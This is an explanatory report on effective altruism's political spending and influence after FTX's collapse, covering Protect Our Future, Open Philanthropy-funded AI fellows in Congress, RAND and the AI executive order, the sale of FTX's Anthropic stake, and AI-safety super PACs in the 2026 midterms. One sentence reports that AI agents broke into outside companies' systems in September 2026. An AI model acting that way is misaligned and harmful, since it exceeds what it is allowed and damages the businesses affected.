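Public statements are weaker evidence. Balint and García gave up donations to distance themselves from a man accused of fraud, and they would have had the same reason to do so if he had no connection to effective altruism. Nobody appears to have surveyed members of Congress or their staff about the movement before and after the collapse, so any claim about how much its standing in Washington fell is a guess.

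The movement's leaders tried to separate its ideas from Bankman-Fried's conduct. William MacAskill, who had introduced him to earning to give, wrote on Twitter on the day of the bankruptcy that if people at FTX had committed fraud, they had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. Critics thought this understated the leaders' responsibility. Tiku's article that month argued that the movement had shielded Bankman-Fried from scrutiny. In March 2023, Time magazine reported that former Alameda colleagues had warned several leaders about his character and business conduct, beginning in 2018.

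Effective altruism leaders who had heard that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy could have kept their distance, but they let him become one of the movement's best-known members and donors. That failure of judgment was relevant to officials deciding whether to take the movement's advice on unlikely disasters. Critics could make this argument without showing that anyone had foreseen the fraud, which professional investors also missed. The earliest warnings cannot have been about FTX customers' deposits, because FTX did not open until 2019.

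### An investigation from inside

Some of the closest scrutiny of Protect Our Future came from the effective altruist whose forum post quoted the political scientist Ray La Raja. After the midterms, the writer checked 27 candidates the group had endorsed for connections to cryptocurrency and found at least one for 16 of them. These connections included favourable public statements, seats on congressional committees that oversee the industry, and support from the crypto super PAC Web3 Forward. The writer, who disclosed having volunteered for Bernie Sanders's 2020 campaign, put the findings to Protect Our Future's president and spokesman and received no reply.

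The post also found a smaller committee, Opportunity for Tomorrow, which had the same address and treasurer as Protect Our Future and only one donor, Bankman-Fried. Three of the four candidates it supported had spoken in favour of crypto. The post also reported that Sean McElwee, whose firm did paid polling for Protect Our Future, sat on the crypto advisory council of Maxwell Frost, the Florida candidate. By the author's account, McElwee had urged Protect Our Future to endorse Frost. If so, a personal connection may explain the endorsement just as well as a crypto agenda would.

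Sixteen out of 27 is less damning than it sounds because the test was loose. Balint qualified partly because of "light sympathies" towards blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. Peter Welch, who was running for the Senate in Vermont, qualified partly because he had co-sponsored a banking bill that included a study of blockchain. One reader pointed out that the figure meant little unless one knew how many other members of Congress would have met the same standard. Another checked the claims about a subcommittee that oversees commodity trading, and the author agreed to issue a correction.

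A third reader offered a better test. Web3 Forward had spent money on 14 candidates, eight of whom were on Protect Our Future's list. The crypto industry had chosen those 14 itself, so the result did not depend on the author's judgment of which candidates were friendly to it. The overlap is suggestive, but both committees were looking for Democrats who were likely to win, so they would have chosen some of the same people even if neither cared about the other's cause.

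The forum's moderators classed the post as a personal blog under their policy on politics, which made it less visible. Several readers objected, and one argued that credible allegations of misconduct should be exempt from the rule. Another reader thought the exact motive hardly mattered, because politicians know who paid for their advertisements and who will decide whether to pay again. This reader argued that a committee that depends on one very rich donor will serve that donor's business interests even if it chooses every candidate honestly, and concluded that effective altruists should probably not have a political committee unless it was independent of any such donor.

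## How did the reporting come to connect Bankman-Fried with AI safety influence?

After Bankman-Fried lost his fortune, Open Philanthropy was effective altruism's dominant funder. In the autumn of 2023 Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for POLITICO, began a series on its spending in Washington. The series was mainly about Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. Bankman-Fried's own connection to AI safety consisted of a set of grants and a $500 million investment in the AI company Anthropic. By 2026 Anthropic's opponents were using that investment against the company.

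### Fellows in Congress

The series opened on 13 October 2023 with "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". Lazzaro (2023) summarised the article's findings four days later in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, and his three main allies on AI each had such a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people to work temporarily in government. The summary does not mention Bankman-Fried.

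Many of the people POLITICO interviewed saw a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to the companies that Congress was thinking of regulating. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Blumenthal's committee was considering whether to require a licence to build large AI models. A company with a big legal department could get one more easily than a start-up, so a safety rule might also protect the leading companies from competition.

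Critics also feared that the fellows would steer Congress away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". Congress passes few technology laws, and a senator who spends the year on the risk that AI escapes human control has less time for harms that people already suffer.

The payments are much easier to document than their effect. Someone who already worried about AI catastrophe would probably give a senator the same advice regardless of who paid their salary. The funding could still matter a lot, because it determined how many people with that worry worked in the Senate. Open Philanthropy was not the only such funder. On 3 December POLITICO ran another article by Bordelon, on congressional AI staff funded by Google, Microsoft and other technology companies.

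### RAND and the executive order

In mid-December Bordelon reported that RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government, had helped write President Biden's October executive order on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) later published a letter to RAND from its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, that drew heavily on this article. By Cruz's account of the article, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was also a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic and a board member of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI fellows in government with Open Philanthropy's support.

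An AI researcher told POLITICO, in a passage quoted by Liberty Nation, that RAND had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation". DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, responded that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results. According to Cruz, RAND also said it had only offered initial recommendations for some provisions.

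The public record supports the claim that RAND's ideas influenced the executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Jeff Alstott, a RAND director, made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, and Cruz found all six in the order. Because Alstott made them in open testimony, the record also weakens any suggestion that RAND was hiding its aims.

Critics in POLITICO's reporting feared that the fellows would distract Congress from regulating the industry. Cruz had nearly the opposite complaint, that the executive order regulated it too much and would let officials police speech. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, when most of its money came from Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that in other letters that year, Cruz told federal agencies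 that outside-funded fellows might be serving their funders, and named Moskovitz. The article also cautions that an official's past ties to a think tank don't prove that its donors dictated the official's opinions.

By the summer of 2024, anyone could look up who was paying whom, although Lazzaro had called the influence covert. Cruz's footnotes cite Open Philanthropy's own grant pages and Horizon's public list of fellows.

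### What FTX money paid for

Bankman-Fried's charitable money reached AI safety mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in late February 2022. Its staff reported in an EA Forum update that the fund had made 262 grants and investments by June, worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million, or 15 per cent of the money. Pandemics and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million, and projects to build effective altruism received $34 million.

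The fund made most of its AI grants through "regrantors", more than 100 outsiders to whom it had given budgets of their own. Larger examples from the update include:

- $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model
- $1.5 million for a mathematician at Cornell, Lionel Levine, and his collaborators to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend
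- $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for two people to work on AI policy and skilled immigration for three years
- up to $490,000 for a summer course in AI safety for as many as 100 students

Only the third of these grants was aimed at policy. Protect Our Future spent more than ten times as much on Carrick Flynn's race alone. The grants could have affected Washington indirectly, for example if a student who took the summer course later advised a senator, but that would take years and nobody has traced it.

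The fund continued after June, so $20 million is not a final figure. Between May and September 2022, for instance, FTX sent money to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported that FTX's new managers went to court in October 2023 for records of these payments, after the center refused to hand them over. The managers were looking for money they could recover for creditors, and did not allege in their request that the center took part in the fraud.

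The FTX estate recovered money from Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, so some of Bankman-Fried's giving went back to the people he had taken it from. In a discussion on *habryka's quick takes*, Effective Ventures said it had already secured the funds for its settlements with the estate. It said it would not use donations given to particular projects, except money that had originally come from FTX. A commenter thought the charity's American arm had probably concluded that it had no workable defence for the payments it received in 2022.

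### The Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried's largest link to AI safety by far was his investment in Anthropic. He put in $500 million when investors valued the company at $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). That is 25 times what the Future Fund had given to AI projects by June 2022. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic with an emphasis on safety, so the investment suited an effective altruist who worried about AI. It was also a bet on a fast-growing company, and it gave FTX shares it could sell.

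FTX's managers sold the Anthropic shares. A bankruptcy judge approved the plan in February 2024, and in March the estate sold two-thirds of its holding for $884 million, as Unchained (2024) reported. By then the stake was about 8 per cent of Anthropic, which had since issued new shares to other investors. The buyers included Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's first employer, which bought nearly $100 million worth. Haqshanas reports in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* that the estate later sold its last 15 million shares at about $30 each, for more than $450 million. Altogether the estate received over $1.3 billion, about 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid.

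The $500 million investment helped Anthropic early on, when it was a large part of what the company had raised. After the sales, though, FTX owned none of Anthropic and had no financial interest in what Anthropic did in Washington.

The money for the fellows and the RAND grant came from Moskovitz, not Bankman-Fried. Shared ideas and a small group of people who moved between the same organisations connect the two funders. Flynn, for example, had done contract work for Open Philanthropy before Bankman-Fried's committee backed him.

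### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, several industry leaders called for slower development. President Trump replied that the danger was a hoax, and his officials blamed effective altruism. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a senior official there, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Scribner reported. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks also suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which helped set off the debate, was "orchestrated".

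The conservative writer Crozier (2026) argued in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that groups warning about AI had backing from Anthropic's allies. The argument resembled POLITICO's 2023 reporting on who paid for AI advice, but focused on Anthropic instead of Open Philanthropy.

A day later, Strom (2026) brought FTX into the story in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. He pointed out that Bankman-Fried had led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022. He added that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the safety groups all knew one another through effective altruism, and that Bankman-Fried had courted Washington with similar arguments for regulating crypto. Strom concluded that this was no coincidence, because largely the same people were involved.

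Strom is right about the funding round, and Time magazine has found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but his conclusion needs more support. An investor's crimes are not evidence about a company he bought shares in. The lobbying comparison is stronger, because a company can use regulation to hold back its rivals. But that suspicion applies to any business that asks to be regulated, and the way to test it is to read the rules the business proposes.

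In the same month, a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote a memo against effective altruism, and it circulated among the president's staff. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and listed the people at Anthropic with connections to the movement. These included the company's president, Daniela Amodei, whose husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led Open Philanthropy. The memo also covered animal welfare, abortion and rights for "digital minds". Curi and Caputo noted that it mentioned Bankman-Fried without linking him to any of these issues.

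Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother Dario has said he is not a member. But someone can reject the label and still share the movement's beliefs about AI.

Left-wing critics also used Bankman-Fried in their arguments. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) recalled that effective altruism had faded from view after FTX fell, and argued that rich technologists had embraced it because it justified their wealth.

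*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the administration's campaign as an attempt to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it turned into legislation. If so, there was little sign that it was working, since 63 per cent of Americans in a POLITICO poll that Forlini cited thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

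### The super PACs of 2026

The midterm elections brought the first large sums spent on AI as a political issue. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Public First Action, a nonprofit on the other side, campaigns for AI safety rules and works with three super PACs. It had received $20 million from Anthropic by July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and the total later reached $40 million.

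Anthropic paid to promote safety rules, but Brockman paid to fight them, which complicates the charge that such rules are a scheme to protect the industry's leaders. The charge could still be true of Anthropic.

The safety side spent more than the industry side. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, counted $44.4 million of independent expenditures by AI safety and "AI populist" PACs up to 6 November, against $27.9 million from the industry-aligned side. Gage uses "AI populist" for groups that object less to the technology than to the companies controlling it. The industry figure may be a little low, because Hashim and Irwin had already counted $28.4 million in mid-October. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, put the safety side's total at $48 million, including money from individual donors.

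The table sets these PACs beside Protect Our Future, the nearest precedent for effective altruist money in House races.

| | Protect Our Future, 2022 | AI safety and populist PACs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures | $24.2 million | $44.4 million |
| Main donors | Bankman-Fried, about 95 per cent | Anthropic, technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |
| Disclosure | Named its donors, after a false start | Super PACs name donors; affiliated nonprofits need not |
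| Stated issue | Pandemic prevention | AI regulation |
| Costliest defeat | Carrick Flynn, Oregon | Alex Bores, New York |

The biggest change is the broader set of donors. If one of them had gone bankrupt in 2026, the others could have carried on, although losing Anthropic would have been a severe setback. Gage and Curi don't name FTX or Bankman-Fried among the donors, but some of those they do name come from circles he once belonged to. Jane Street employees helped fund one group, and Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backed another. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active among New York's effective altruists, told Curi that he began giving because Leading the Future reminded him of the crypto industry's outsized influence in 2024.

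Disclosure has not clearly improved. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), like Guarding Against Pandemics. Anthropic's $40 million gift to the nonprofit is public, but other gifts may not be.

Bankman-Fried's critics suspected that pandemic prevention was a cover for his business interests. Anthropic's stated cause is the regulation of its own industry, so voters can easily see its business interest, even if they can't tell how far it drives the spending. But NBC News (2026) found that early ads from both AI networks, for primaries in Texas and North Carolina, did not mention AI. Some of Flynn's ads had similarly praised his support for seniors.

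#### What the money won

By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed in the primaries had won, and Public First Action's candidates had lost only once. Many of the candidates were heavy favourites, so these results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto and AI super PACs won the races they were almost certain to win, but that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

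In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage lists, including a Senate seat in South Carolina. Public First Action's spokespeople called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But most of the Republicans whom Public First's network supported also lost, while its Democrats won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so party explains that pattern better than AI policy does.

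The swing against Republicans could also explain most of the populist groups' perfect record. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because two groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans. The swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles.

Public opinion probably affected the elections more than either side's advertising. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) described voters' anger at data centres as a force in several important races. Voters also voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by Gage's count.

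The closest parallel to Flynn's race was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Safety-minded super PACs spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). If Fortune and Gage were counting the same groups, more than two-fifths of the safety side's money for the whole cycle went to that primary. Protect Our Future had put 47 per cent of its advertising into Flynn's race.

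PACs spent $19 million trying to get Bores into Congress, and he lost to Micah Lasher. But Lasher promised on election night not to take his cues from either AI company, and Hashim and Irwin reported that he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI.
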